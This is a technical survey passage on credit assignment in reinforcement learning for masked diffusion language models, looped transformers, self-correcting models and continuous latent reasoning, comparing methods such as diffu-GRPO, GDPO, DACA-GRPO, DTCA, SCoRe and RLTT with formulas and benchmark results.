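### Estimating the probability of an answer

An autoregressive model easily supplies the probability that a policy gradient needs, because the context of each token is always the text to its left:

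$$\log p_\theta(y \mid c) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid c,\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the tokens of the answer and $c$ is the prompt. One pass of the network gives every term. In a masked diffusion model, the context of a token depends on which other tokens the model has already committed. Four tokens can appear one at a time in 24 different orders, and the exact probability of the text is a sum over all of them. For 128 tokens the number of orders has 216 digits.

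The step-by-step probabilities that image methods use would also work for text, but they take a pass of a large network for every step the trainer includes. Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, chose a cheaper approximation. Their method, diffu-GRPO, blanks out the whole answer, hides a random part of the prompt, runs the network once, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

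$$\log \tilde p_\theta(y \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{c'}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid c', \text{blank})\right],$$

where $c'$ is the partly hidden prompt. The ratio for each token compares this one-pass probability before and after an update. The rest is GRPO with equal credit for every token.

The approximation treats tokens as independent. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "New York" or "Los Angeles". When both positions are blank, it gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each in the second. The approximation multiplies these probabilities, so it assigns 0.25 to "New York", whose true probability is 0.5, and also 0.25 to "New Angeles", which the model would almost never write.

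This weakens the case for equal credit, because the earlier proof that equal credit is correct on average requires the gradient of the move the sampler actually made. Diffu-GRPO treats a token chosen at step 60, when nearly all the other text was filled in, as if the model had chosen it at step 1, before any text was filled in. It therefore assigns the final judgment to the tokens rather than to the steps that produced them.

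*Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* calls the one-pass estimate severely biased. Its method, GDPO, instead uses a lower bound on the log-probability of the whole answer, estimated by blanking out different fractions of the text. In *DACA-GRPO*, Monsefi, Culver and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA with GDPO and with diffu-GRPO. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, GDPO solved 74.7 percent of problems with 512-token answers, while diffu-GRPO solved 47.9 percent. On MATH-500 the gap was only 1.5 points. Both methods gave every token equal credit, but GDPO also differs in applying one ratio to the whole answer, so the estimate may not explain all of the Countdown result.

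Monsefi and colleagues propose another repair. They divide the answer's positions into $K$ groups, usually four, and blank out one group at a time, so the network predicts each token with three quarters of the answer visible. They average this estimate with the one-pass estimate, because generation starts from blanks and training became unstable without that term. In a test of writing structured data in a required format, the change raised diffu-GRPO's success rate from 69.4 to 79.2 percent. They do not use this method on Countdown or Sudoku, where three quarters of a short answer nearly determines the rest and the model learns only to fill trivial gaps.

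### Rewarding answers that were on track early

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Step-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning in Diffusion Large Language Models*, describe models that fill most of their steps with repetitive or empty text. These models then have to solve the whole problem in a few steps, but they still earn the full reward if the answer is right. To address this, the researchers reward progress during denoising, which they call a denoising process reward in the version published as *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2026). They considered asking people to label intermediate states, but scattered words and blanks are hard to judge, so they estimate progress from final answers.

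The trainer generates a group of $G$ answers to a question and checks them. For each answer it picks a random intermediate state $x_t$, completes the text from there $N$ times, and compares the accuracy of those completions with the accuracy of the group:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{completion } j \text{ from } x_t \text{ is correct}\big] - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} r_k .$$

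All the answers in the group started from blanks, so their average accuracy estimates the value of the blank start without extra completions. $R_i$ therefore estimates $V(x_t) - V(x_T)$, the sum of the step gains up to that point. The general form of the rule compares two random intermediate states, but this would double the number of completions.

The trainer adds $R_i$ only to answers that already have a positive advantage:

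$$A_i^{\text{total}} = A_i + \mathbf{1}[A_i > 0]\, R_i, \qquad A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G).$$

In preliminary experiments, Xie and colleagues normalised the process reward across the whole group, which made the model worse. Correct answers with no measured progress fell below the average, so training discouraged them. The condition also keeps the trainer from rewarding progress that ended in a wrong answer.

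Suppose two of four answers are right, and the trainer completes each intermediate state three times:

| Final answer | Correct completions | $A_i$ | $R_i$ | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 of 3 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| Right | 1 of 3 | +0.50 | −0.17 | +0.33 |
| Wrong | 2 of 3 | −0.50 | +0.17 (ignored) | −0.50 |
| Wrong | 0 of 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 (ignored) | −0.50 |

The second answer looks lucky, and it gets one-third as much credit as the first. The third answer was on track at first but went wrong later. Scoring each step by its gain would credit the early steps and penalise the later ones, but here every token in that answer gets −0.50.

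The process reward gives the total in the last column to every token in the answer, including those the model committed after the state $x_t$, so despite its name it does not divide credit among steps. It changes how strongly training reinforces a whole trajectory, and it favours correct trajectories whose chances of success improved early. In this it resembles the method for few-step image generators that rewards them for producing good images in earlier steps. It also does not distinguish early reasoning from an early answer, because once the right answer is permanent, all completions will be correct whatever the surrounding text contains.

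Xie and colleagues trained LLaDA on four tasks. Each table cell shows the accuracy in percent, first with diffu-GRPO and then with the process reward. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and the Sudoku puzzles use a four-by-four grid.

| Task | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 33.2 → 51.6 | 31.3 → 52.0 | 37.1 → 56.3 |
| Sudoku | 18.4 → 22.4 | 12.9 → 20.3 | 11.0 → 16.1 |
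| GSM8K | 72.6 → 72.9 | 79.8 → 82.2 | 81.9 → 82.4 |
| MATH-500 | 33.2 → 32.0 | 37.2 → 40.0 | 39.2 → 38.4 |

The improvement is large on Countdown, small on GSM8K, and absent at two of three lengths on MATH-500. When Monsefi and colleagues trained LLaDA with ordinary diffu-GRPO, it solved 50.0 percent of Countdown problems at 128 tokens, almost as many as Xie and colleagues' model. Two baseline runs can differ by nearly as much as the process reward seemed to add at that length, so even the Countdown result needs some caution. The process reward's lead at 512 tokens is harder to explain this way.

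Formatting may also explain some of the difference. In one published example, the target is 31 and the model trained with diffu-GRPO correctly writes 69 − 14 − 24. The evaluation scores its reasoning as right but its answer as wrong, apparently because the answer lacks the required closing marks.

The clearest effect is on timing. Xie and colleagues stopped generation at various points, filled all the remaining blanks at once, and checked the result. At step 32 of 64, accuracy on Countdown was 27.3 percent with the process reward and 6.6 percent without it. On GSM8K it was 30.9 against 24.3 percent, although the two models finished within 0.3 points of each other. This is to be expected, since the rule rewards getting on track early. On Countdown, however, the model trained with the process reward was slightly behind until step 24 (2.0 against 4.7 percent) and then jumped ahead. By step 32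 it had probably written out a working expression and only had to copy the final answer.

Xie and colleagues also gave finished responses to GPT-5 and asked whether someone who followed the reasoning would arrive at the stated answer. A substantially higher share passed with the process reward on both Countdown and GSM8K. In one example, the task is to make 91 from 12, 71 and 32. The diffu-GRPO model adds 71 and 12 to get 83, then claims that subtracting 32 gives 91, an error this kind of check can catch. The model trained with the process reward correctly writes 71 + 32 − 12.

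That result is good evidence that the printed reasoning became more consistent with the answer. But GPT-5 judged only the finished text, not the order in which the model filled it in, and a model can make its reasoning consistent by writing it after the answer. A model that solves more problems will also tend to pass more often, because a wrong answer rarely follows from sound arithmetic.

### Giving credit only to the tokens a step fills

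Comparing alternatives from the same state comes closer to step-level credit. *Diffusion-State Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Oba, Furuta and Okazaki, 2026) takes a partly filled text, fills the remaining blanks in two different ways, and scores both results with the usual answer check. Each filling's credit is its score minus the average of the two. Only the newly filled tokens receive this credit, because the earlier tokens are the same in both versions and cannot explain the difference in score.

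The branches need no further passes through the network during generation, since the model has already predicted every blank. They still have the "New Angeles" problem, because the method samples all the blanks independently. Oba and colleagues mostly branch from late states, where fewer blanks remain. Adding this signal improved both diffu-GRPO and a second training method on mathematics and puzzles, with the largest gains on puzzles.

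One-step completions seem less damaging for text than they were in some image experiments. *Back on Track* (2026) uses them to score intermediate states and finds that looking 16 steps ahead improves accuracy on GSM8K by only 1.6 percent while using 44 percent more computing time. Xie and colleagues, however, got noisy rewards and weaker results with a single completion per state, while three or more worked well. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models*, instead train a second network to estimate the states' values and report more stable training.

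### Weighting tokens by the change in later predictions

All these methods check extra completions or train a value network. DACA-GRPO, from May 2026, instead gets its step-level signal from the predictions the model already makes for the positions each step leaves blank. Other methods discard these predictions, but Monsefi and colleagues save them and measure how much each round of newly filled positions changed them.

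Let $x_0, x_1, \dots$ be saved states, now counting up from the blank start, and let $M_k$ be the positions still blank in state $k$. The change of belief between two saved states is

$$\delta_k = \frac{1}{|M_{k+1}|}\sum_{i \in M_{k+1}} \Big[\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_{k+1}) - \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_k)\Big].$$

Here $y_i$ is the token the model eventually wrote at position $i$. The measure does not use a reference answer. A large positive value means the new tokens made the rest of the model's text much easier to predict.

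The trainer compares $\delta_k$ with the values for the other answers to the same prompt at the same step, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation to get $\bar\delta_k$. It then adjusts the advantage of each token that the model committed in that interval:

$$\tilde A_i = A\,\big(1 + \lambda\, \bar\delta_k\big), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

With six answers per prompt, the factor always lies between 0.79 and 1.21. Suppose two blanks remain after a commitment, and the probability of the eventual token rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in one blank and stays at 0.5 in the other. Then $\delta_k = (\log 4 + 0)/2 \approx 0.69$. If this is one standard deviation above the group's average, the factor is 1.1, so the committed tokens get 10 percent more credit if the answer is right or blame if it is wrong.

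On Countdown, the weights raised diffu-GRPO's accuracy from 50.0 to 57.6 percent at 128 tokens and from 47.9 to 53.8 percent at 512. With GDPO as the base method, the weights lowered accuracy from 62.5 to 60.1 percent at 128 tokens but raised it by 2.1 points at 512. On the two mathematics benchmarks, the average gain across three base methods was between 1.2 and 1.6 points. The weights increased computing time by at most 3.2 percent.

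The largest gain was on Sudoku. With wd1 as the base method, the share of empty cells that the model filled correctly at 512 tokens rose from 34.6 to 70.9 percent. This doubling is surprising because each token's weight changed by at most 21 percent. Monsefi and colleagues attribute it to the close dependence between Sudoku cells, but training on this task may also be sensitive to small changes of any kind. The same weights raised diffu-GRPO's Sudoku score by only 0.9 points at 128 tokens.

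The reported scores also use the best spacing between saved states for each setting. For wd1 on MATH-500 at 256 tokens, the score was 36.7 percent without the weights. With them, it averaged 38.6 percent across six spacings and reached 39.8 percent with the best one, so choosing the best spacing accounts for 1.2 points of the 3.1-point improvement.

### Weighting tokens by part of speech

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *DTCA*, a paper from October 2026, measure how much a single committed token helps the model fill the remaining blanks. Several tokens usually appear in the same step, so they commit each one separately and run the network again. With $x$ as the state before the commitment, $x^{(i)}$ as the state after adding only token $i$, and $M$ as the positions that stay blank, the contribution of the token is

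$$\Delta P_i = \max\left(0,\ \sum_{j \in M} \Big[\max_v\, p_j(v \mid x^{(i)}) - \max_v\, p_j(v \mid x)\Big]\right).$$

The inner maximum is the highest probability the model assigns to any token at that position. A commitment therefore scores well if it makes the model's predictions for the blanks more certain, and scores zero if it makes them less certain.

Running the network again for every token would be too slow during training, and the estimates vary a lot between samples. Chen and colleagues therefore collect the estimates before training and average them by part of speech. Verbs helped most, followed by nouns and proper nouns, while determiners such as "the" helped little. They then linearly rescale the averages into fixed weights $w$ between 0.8 and 1.2.

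DTCA uses the weights twice. It first scores each denoising step by adding up $w(1-p)$ over the tokens that the step committed, where $p$ is the model's confidence in the token at that moment. It trains on the highest-scoring steps until they account for 70 percent of the total, with a minimum of two steps and a maximum of 32. Within a selected step $t$, it divides the answer's advantage among a set of tokens $B_t$:

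$$A_{t,i} = A\,\frac{w_i}{\text{mean}_{k \in B_t}\, w_k}.$$

The set contains the tokens that the step committed, plus the eventual tokens at other blanks if the model already gave them a probability of at least 0.2. With one verb of weight 1.2 and one determiner of weight 0.8, an advantage of 1 becomes 1.2 for the verb and 0.8 for the determiner. Training uses the actual intermediate states, whereas diffu-GRPO treats every token as if it had been predicted from an entirely blank text.

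A further adjustment estimates whether each update would make the model's predictions more or less spread out, and rescales the two kinds of update to balance them. The table gives accuracy in percent. DTCA builds on RLDF, an earlier method that also trains on selected denoising steps.

| Method | MATH-500, 128 | 256 | 512 | GSM8K, 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 30.8 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 83.2 | 82.9 |
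| RLDF | 36.2 | 41.2 | 42.6 | 77.2 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| DTCA, equal credit within steps | 36.2 | 39.4 | 41.2 | 77.1 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| DTCA, no balancing | 37.4 | 41.8 | 39.8 | 78.3 | 83.9 | 81.9 |
| DTCA | 39.8 | 43.2 | 44.0 | 80.6 | 85.3 | 85.4 |

Replacing the weights with equal credit inside each step removed all of DTCA's lead over RLDF. But using the weights without the balancing adjustment did little, and at 512 tokens it was worse than RLDF on both benchmarks, so the gain seems to depend on combining the two. One percentage point on MATH-500 is only five problems, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

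Once training starts, DTCA's weights don't depend on what a particular token did. A verb gets the same weight whether it sets up the right calculation or the wrong one, and only the final answer distinguishes the two cases. In arithmetic, a wrong number often directly causes a wrong answer, but numbers rank below verbs, nouns and proper nouns because they help less in predicting the other words.

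### Whether a large change of belief marks a good step

The three rules measure different things, and only one of them checks intermediate states against the right answer:

| Rule | What it measures | Uses the right answer to measure it | What receives the adjusted credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising process reward | Improved chance of success since the blank start | Yes | Every token, in answers with positive advantage |
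| DACA-GRPO | Change in predictions of the model's own later text | No | Tokens committed in that interval |
| DTCA | Average help to later commitments, by part of speech | No | Tokens at selected steps |

A problem might ask how many pens a shop has left after selling 5 from 12 boxes of 7. If the model fills in "12 + 7" early, the later blanks for "19" and "14" become easy to predict. The model's predictions therefore change a lot, while its chance of reaching the right answer, 79, falls sharply. Filling in "12 × 7" would change the predictions by a similar amount, because it also makes the next numbers easy to predict, but it would raise the chance of success.

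The algebra of $\delta_k$ leads to the same conclusion. If the trainer saves every state and adds up the changes, weighting each by the number of remaining blanks, everything between the start and each token's commitment cancels:

$$\sum_k |M_{k+1}|\,\delta_k = \sum_{i} \Big[\log p_\theta(y_i \mid \text{state before its commitment}) - \log p_\theta(y_i \mid \text{blank})\Big].$$

The second term is essentially diffu-GRPO's one-pass estimate, and the first uses the states in which the model actually chose the tokens. The total therefore measures how strongly the answer's tokens depend on one another, which the independence assumption misses. A coherent wrong answer can score as highly as a coherent right one, and so can a stock phrase whose first words make the rest predictable.

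In DACA-GRPO, the final judgment determines whether a step gets credit or blame, and a large change in the model's predictions only increases the amount. In the example, the answer of 14 is wrong, so "12 + 7" rightly gets extra blame. The rule goes wrong when a good step leads to a wrong answer, or the reverse. If the model writes "12 × 7 = 84" and then makes a subtraction error, the multiplication gets extra blame too. Such errors should partly average out over many answers, because correct multiplications lead to correct answers more often than incorrect ones do. A large change is therefore better evidence that a step affected the outcome than that the step was good.

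Monsefi and colleagues tried weighting each change by comparing it with the others in the same answer, the most direct way to find an answer's decisive steps. On MATH-500, this averaged 36.9 percent at 256 tokens and 39.3 percent at 512, about the same as equal credit (36.7 and 39.6). The weights helped more reliably when the trainer compared different answers at the same step, so part of their benefit may come from identifying unusual answers instead of important steps.

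Predictions can give better evidence if the trainer knows the correct answer. *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) scores partial reasoning by the probability that the model gives to that answer. These scores tracked correctness more closely than those of a model built specifically to judge reasoning steps. The score is still a prediction of the outcome, so it would reward a lucky guess, but it distinguishes a change towards the right answer from a change towards whatever the model was going to write.

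Completing the text many times before and after each large change of belief would show how often such changes improve the chance of success. Neither Monsefi and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report this test. The closest evidence is an experiment by Yeom and colleagues on 640 multiple-choice problems, with one position in the text reserved for the answer. When they kept that position blank until halfway through generation, LLaDA's accuracy rose from 86.7 to 90.0 percent. Delaying a reasoning token that would have appeared at about the same time as the answer raised it only to 87.5 percent. For Dream-7B, another masked diffusion model, delaying the answer raised accuracy from 55.3 to 69.7 percent, while delaying a reasoning token barely changed it. Yeom and colleagues did not measure changes of belief, but filling in the answer early probably makes much of the later text more predictable,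 and in this experiment it lowered accuracy.

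## Repeated drafts, looped layers and continuous thoughts

A model that writes a complete draft and then revises it can change anything in the draft, including the answer. The draft is the intermediate state, and because it is ordinary text, a person can read it and an answer check can score it like the final version. Looped layers and continuous thoughts also revise an intermediate state, but nobody can read that state directly, so training has to connect it to the final judgment in some other way.

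### Rewarding the improvement between drafts

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, asked a model to solve a problem, told it that there might be an error, and asked it to rewrite the solution. The instruction was the same whether or not the first answer was right. Before the paper's reinforcement learning, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 percent of MATH-500 problems on its first attempt but only 41.4 percent on its second.

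Rewarding only the second answer did not teach the model to correct itself. Both answers improved, but the gap between them did not widen, and the model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases. A model can earn the full reward either by fixing a bad first answer or by getting the first answer right and copying it, and copying was apparently easier to learn.

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards good second answers while penalising any drift in the first answers from those of the original model, so there are still errors to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and gives the second one a bonus,

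$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which trains SCoRe as a comparison method, sets $\alpha$ to 10. The second answer then earns:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −10 |

The total is $(1+\alpha)r_2 - \alpha r_1$. Because $r_1$ is already settled when the model writes its second answer, subtracting it does not change the average update to that answer, by the averaging argument for equal credit. This leaves the ordinary reward multiplied by 11. For the second answer, the bonus therefore mainly makes corrections count for more than the first answer's reward and the penalty for drift.

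The bonus could have a worse effect if training also credited it to the first answer. A wrong answer followed by a right one would then earn 11 points, against 2 for two right answers, and the model might learn to get the first answer wrong. Kumar and colleagues' results show no sign of this, since first answers were right 60.0 percent of the time with or without the bonus.

After both stages of training, accuracy rose from 60.0 percent on the first attempt to 64.4 percent on the second. Second-attempt accuracy was 62.6 percent without the bonus and 61.4 percent without the first stage, so the bonus accounted for nine of the 500 problems. The whole method had a clearer effect on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, where accuracy rose from 52.4 percent on the first attempt to 64.6 percent on the second. The original model improved by only three points between attempts. Kumar and colleagues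 trained a single round of correction, so longer series of drafts may behave differently.

### The same target after every pass

Small recursive reasoners also revise an answer repeatedly, but they do most of their intermediate work in hidden vectors. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) built one with about seven million parameters for puzzles such as Sudoku. It keeps a proposed answer and a separate set of hidden vectors. In each cycle, the network updates the hidden vectors six times and then the answer once. Three cycles make a pass, and the model can make up to 16 passes.

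Training compares the proposed answer with the correct one after every pass, a technique called deep supervision. If $h^{(j)}$ is the hidden state after pass $j$ and $y^*$ is the correct answer, the main loss for that pass is

$$\ell_j = -\log p_\theta\big(y^* \mid h^{(j)}\big), \qquad h^{(j)} = F_\theta\big(\mathrm{sg}(h^{(j-1)}),\, x\big),$$

where $x$ is the puzzle, $F_\theta$ is one full pass, and $\mathrm{sg}$ stops the gradient. The next pass starts from the previous state, but its errors do not send any signal back into the pass that produced that state.

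This makes the credit entirely local. If the third pass leaves the answer unchanged but writes notes that let the fourth pass solve the puzzle, the third pass gets no credit. Each pass is trained to produce the whole answer as though it were the last. Training also provides the right entry for every cell of a puzzle, so unlike the reinforcement-learning methods above, it does not need to sample alternatives and compare their scores.

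Deep supervision seems to matter a great deal, even though it is short-sighted. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites an ARC Prize Foundation analysis of an earlier model trained the same way. Supervising every pass raised that model's accuracy on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual grid puzzles, from 19 to 39 percent, while the recursion inside each pass added only about three points. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) also finds that deep supervision seems to be a main contributor to performance on these puzzles and on hard Sudoku.

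Accuracy also depends on how far back the gradient flows within a pass. When Jolicoeur-Martineau let it flow only through the final updates, as the earlier model did, accuracy on hard Sudoku was 56.5 percent. Letting it flow through a full cycle of updates to the notes and answer raised this to 87.4 percent. The notes have no target of their own, so the model learns to write them only from what they contribute to the answer, through the updates the gradient reaches.

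Training a model to give the full answer after every pass may also leave little for later passes to do. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that a trained model's accuracy was 38.3 percent after the first step and 40.5 percent after the last. This fits the training target, which doesn't reward postponing part of the work. But this result comes from one model, and the puzzles it could solve may not have needed many revisions.

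### Rewarding every loop of a looped language model

Reinforcement learning initially did little for looped language models, and Zhu and colleagues found no significant gain from it on Ouro. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, blame the way that standard training assigns credit. Ouro chooses a token from the probabilities after the last of its four loops, so GRPO uses only those probabilities:

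$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{last}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} A\,\nabla_\theta \log P^{(T)}_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\right],$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the tokens of the response, $A$ is its advantage, and $T$ is the number of loops, which here count upwards.

Their alternative, Reward Latent Thought Trajectories (RLTT), passes the hidden state after every loop through the model's output layer. This gives a set of token probabilities $P^{(t)}$ for each loop, and RLTT replaces the single logarithm with a weighted sum:

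$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{RLTT}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \omega_t\, A\,\nabla_\theta \log P^{(t)}_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\right], \qquad \sum_t \omega_t = 1.$$

Williams and Tureci compare three sets of weights:

- uniform weights, $\omega_t = 1/T$;
- progressive weights, $\omega_t = t^\alpha / \sum_s s^\alpha$, which for four loops and $\alpha = 1$ are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4;
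- exit-probability weights, which equal the chance that Ouro's learned stopping mechanism gives to ending after each loop.

Suppose the model emits "7" in a right answer with an advantage of 1, and the four loops give that token probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The direct push on the token's raw score in each loop is $\omega_t(1 - P^{(t)})$:

| Loop | Probability of "7" | Last loop only | Progressive | Uniform |
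|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

With uniform weights, RLTT pushes hardest on the loop that gave the emitted token the lowest probability. It therefore rewards early loops for predicting the last loop's choice, without assessing whether their states were useful. The first loop may have computed something that later loops needed but that the output layer doesn't translate into "7", and RLTT would still pull that state towards "7".

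GRPO still takes the early loops into account despite the zeros in the third column. As *Recurrent Self-Improvement* (2026) notes, the gradient from the last loop passes back through all of them. Nothing random happens between loops, so they are stages of one calculation rather than separate decisions like the steps of an image sampler. The chain rule gives each loop's effect on the token's probability, so plain GRPO has the correct average update apart from the small deviations described earlier.

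RLTT adds terms to that update, and the averaging argument does not cover them. It required the expected gradient to be zero over the moves that the sampler might make, but the model draws its tokens from the last loop, not from loop $t$. With $P^{(T)}$ held fixed,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P^{(T)}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log P^{(t)}_\theta(y)\big] = -\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{(T)} \,\|\, P^{(t)}_\theta\big),$$

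which is zero only when further training cannot bring the two loops closer together. Adding a constant to every advantage would thus change what the early loops learn. RLTT's advantages average zero within a group, which should cancel most of this pull and leave early loops learning the tokens that distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Shorter answers or better reasoning

Williams and Tureci trained Ouro on competition mathematics with GRPO and with RLTT, using exit-probability weights. They gave RLTT a smaller token limit on two of the benchmarks because its responses were shorter. The table gives accuracy in percent. GPQA consists of difficult science questions, which the models did not see in training.

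| Benchmark | Token limit, GRPO / RLTT | 1.4B, GRPO | 1.4B, RLTT | 2.6B, GRPO | 2.6B, RLTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3,072 / 2,048 | 77.4 | 81.2 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| AIME24 | 3,072 / 3,072 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| AIME26 | 3,072 / 3,072 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| BeyondAIME | 3,072 / 3,072 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| GSM8K | 3,072 / 512 | 91.7 | 90.3 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| GPQA | 2,048 / 2,048 | 14.7 | 26.8 | 19.7 | 38.4 |

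RLTT did better in nearly every comparison, often by a wide margin. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, but RLTT's lead on the larger model remained when Williams and Tureci averaged ten random samples per problem. The choice of weights made little difference. On MATH-500, the larger model scored 85.0 percent with uniform weights, 86.8 with progressive weights and 86.0 with exit probabilities.

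Token limits explain a good deal of the gap. On MATH-500 with the larger model and equal limits, the results were:

| Model | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 | 3,072 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.4 | 67.8 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 42.4 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| RLTT | 78.4 | 86.0 | 87.4 | 89.8 |

RLTT's lead falls from 36 points to 9 as the token limit rises. Williams and Tureci stress that the reward depends only on correctness and doesn't favour brevity. But training cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, and the original model scored about 12 points lower at that limit than at 4,096. An unfinished response earned nothing, so the reward did favour finishing in time. Both methods were trained with this incentive, but it may have affected RLTT more strongly.

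The paper also includes a theorem meant to explain the shorter responses. It assumes that every token incurs a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty, averaged over loops for RLTT and taken from the last loop for GRPO. Neither training objective contains such a penalty, so the theorem describes a different problem from the one the models were trained on.

Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Last Loop*, ran the released RLTT code on Ouro-1.4B with responses of up to 16,384 tokens in both training and testing. RLTT lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 61.2 to 50.2 percent, while GRPO raised it to 62.3. On AIME24, the untrained model scored 45.4 percent and the RLTT model 32.5. The RLTT score was higher than the 26.7 percent that Williams and Tureci reported, but the untrained model's score rose more, from 16.7 percent under a 3,072-token limit.

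The two experiments used different training problems, and Zhang's used one random seed, so response length may not be the whole explanation. Still, they suggest that RLTT is much better at making a model reach its answer quickly than at making it solve more problems when it has time. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) report that RLTT's effect also depends on the starting checkpoint. When they trained their own 1.4-billion-parameter looped model with RLTT from an early checkpoint that solved about 30 percent of GSM8K problems, its score rose by 12 points. A stronger checkpoint, which already succeeded on about three quarters of its attempts, did not improve on MATH.

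Zhang also found that the first loop's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over tokens, fell to 23 percent of its original value under RLTT. The formula suggests that both right and wrong answers can make an early loop more certain. After a right answer, training raises the probability that the first loop gives to the emitted token. After a wrong answer, training lowers that probability, and if it was already low, this mainly raises the probability of whichever token the loop had ranked highest.

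Williams and Tureci looked for premature convergence by comparing the hidden states after each loop on 30 problems. With RLTT, similarity to the final state rose from 0.85 after the first loop to 0.87 and then 0.98, so later loops were still changing something. With GRPO, it went from 0.84 to 0.79 and then 0.97. But a state can resemble the final one more closely without being more useful, which is also a problem for the image methods that use resemblance as credit. Stopping the larger model early gives better evidence. With two loops, it solved 81.2 percent of MATH-500 after RLTT and 66.2 percent after GRPO. RLTT's lead was about the same with all four loops, so this advantage was not specific to early stopping.

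Learning the loop weights as well can make the stopping mechanism collapse onto early loops. This happened in a larger run by Marchenko and colleagues when the policy gradient could change the mechanism's probabilities. One possible cause is that after a wrong answer, the model can improve the training objective by shifting weight to loops that gave the emitted tokens a low probability, which are usually the early ones.

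Zhang's own method, ELGO, uses the first loop as a contrast. It keeps the GRPO advantage and adds a pull towards a "teacher" whose token probabilities satisfy

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} = 1.5\,\log P^{(4)} - 0.5\,\log P^{(1)} + \text{constant}.$$

In the example, the probability of "7" rose from 0.1 to 0.8 over the four loops, so the teacher multiplies its final probability by $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ before rescaling all the token probabilities to add up to one. A token whose probability rose during the loops gets extra credit, whereas RLTT favours tokens on which the loops agreed from the start. The teacher comes from an earlier copy of the same model and contains no information about whether the answer is right. ELGO averaged 64.2 percent in Zhang's tests, about two points more than GRPO. All these rules score loops by token probabilities, while another method, LSRL, uses an outside language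 model to grade text decoded from the intermediate states.

### Giving a hidden vector a probability

A written reasoning step has a probability because the model chose it from a list of possible tokens. A continuous thought usually has none. The model calculates

$$h_t = f_\theta(x, h_1, \dots, h_{t-1}),$$

and the same question always produces the same vector. There is no $\log p_\theta(h_t)$ for a policy gradient to increase. Training could still adjust the vector through the probabilities of the answer tokens that follow it, as GRPO does with loops, but it would see only one series of thoughts per question and could not find out whether another would have worked better. Flow models for images had a similar problem, which Liu and colleagues solved by adding noise of a known shape.

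You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, get their randomness from dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the network's units in each run. The resulting vectors vary, but their exact distribution is unknown. The method, SLPO, therefore repeats each step $K = 4$ times with different units switched off, producing vectors $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(K)}$, and fits a simple Gaussian to them:

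$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z^{(k)}_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{1}{Kd}\sum_k \|z^{(k)}_t - \mu_t\|^2 + \epsilon,$$

$$\log \tilde\pi_\theta(h_t) = -\frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2) - \frac{\|h_t - \mu_t\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vector, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the variance from reaching zero. The last line stands in for the missing log-probability. Training moves the average thought $\mu_t$ towards the vector the model happened to produce if the trajectory does better than the others for the same question, and away from it if the trajectory does worse.

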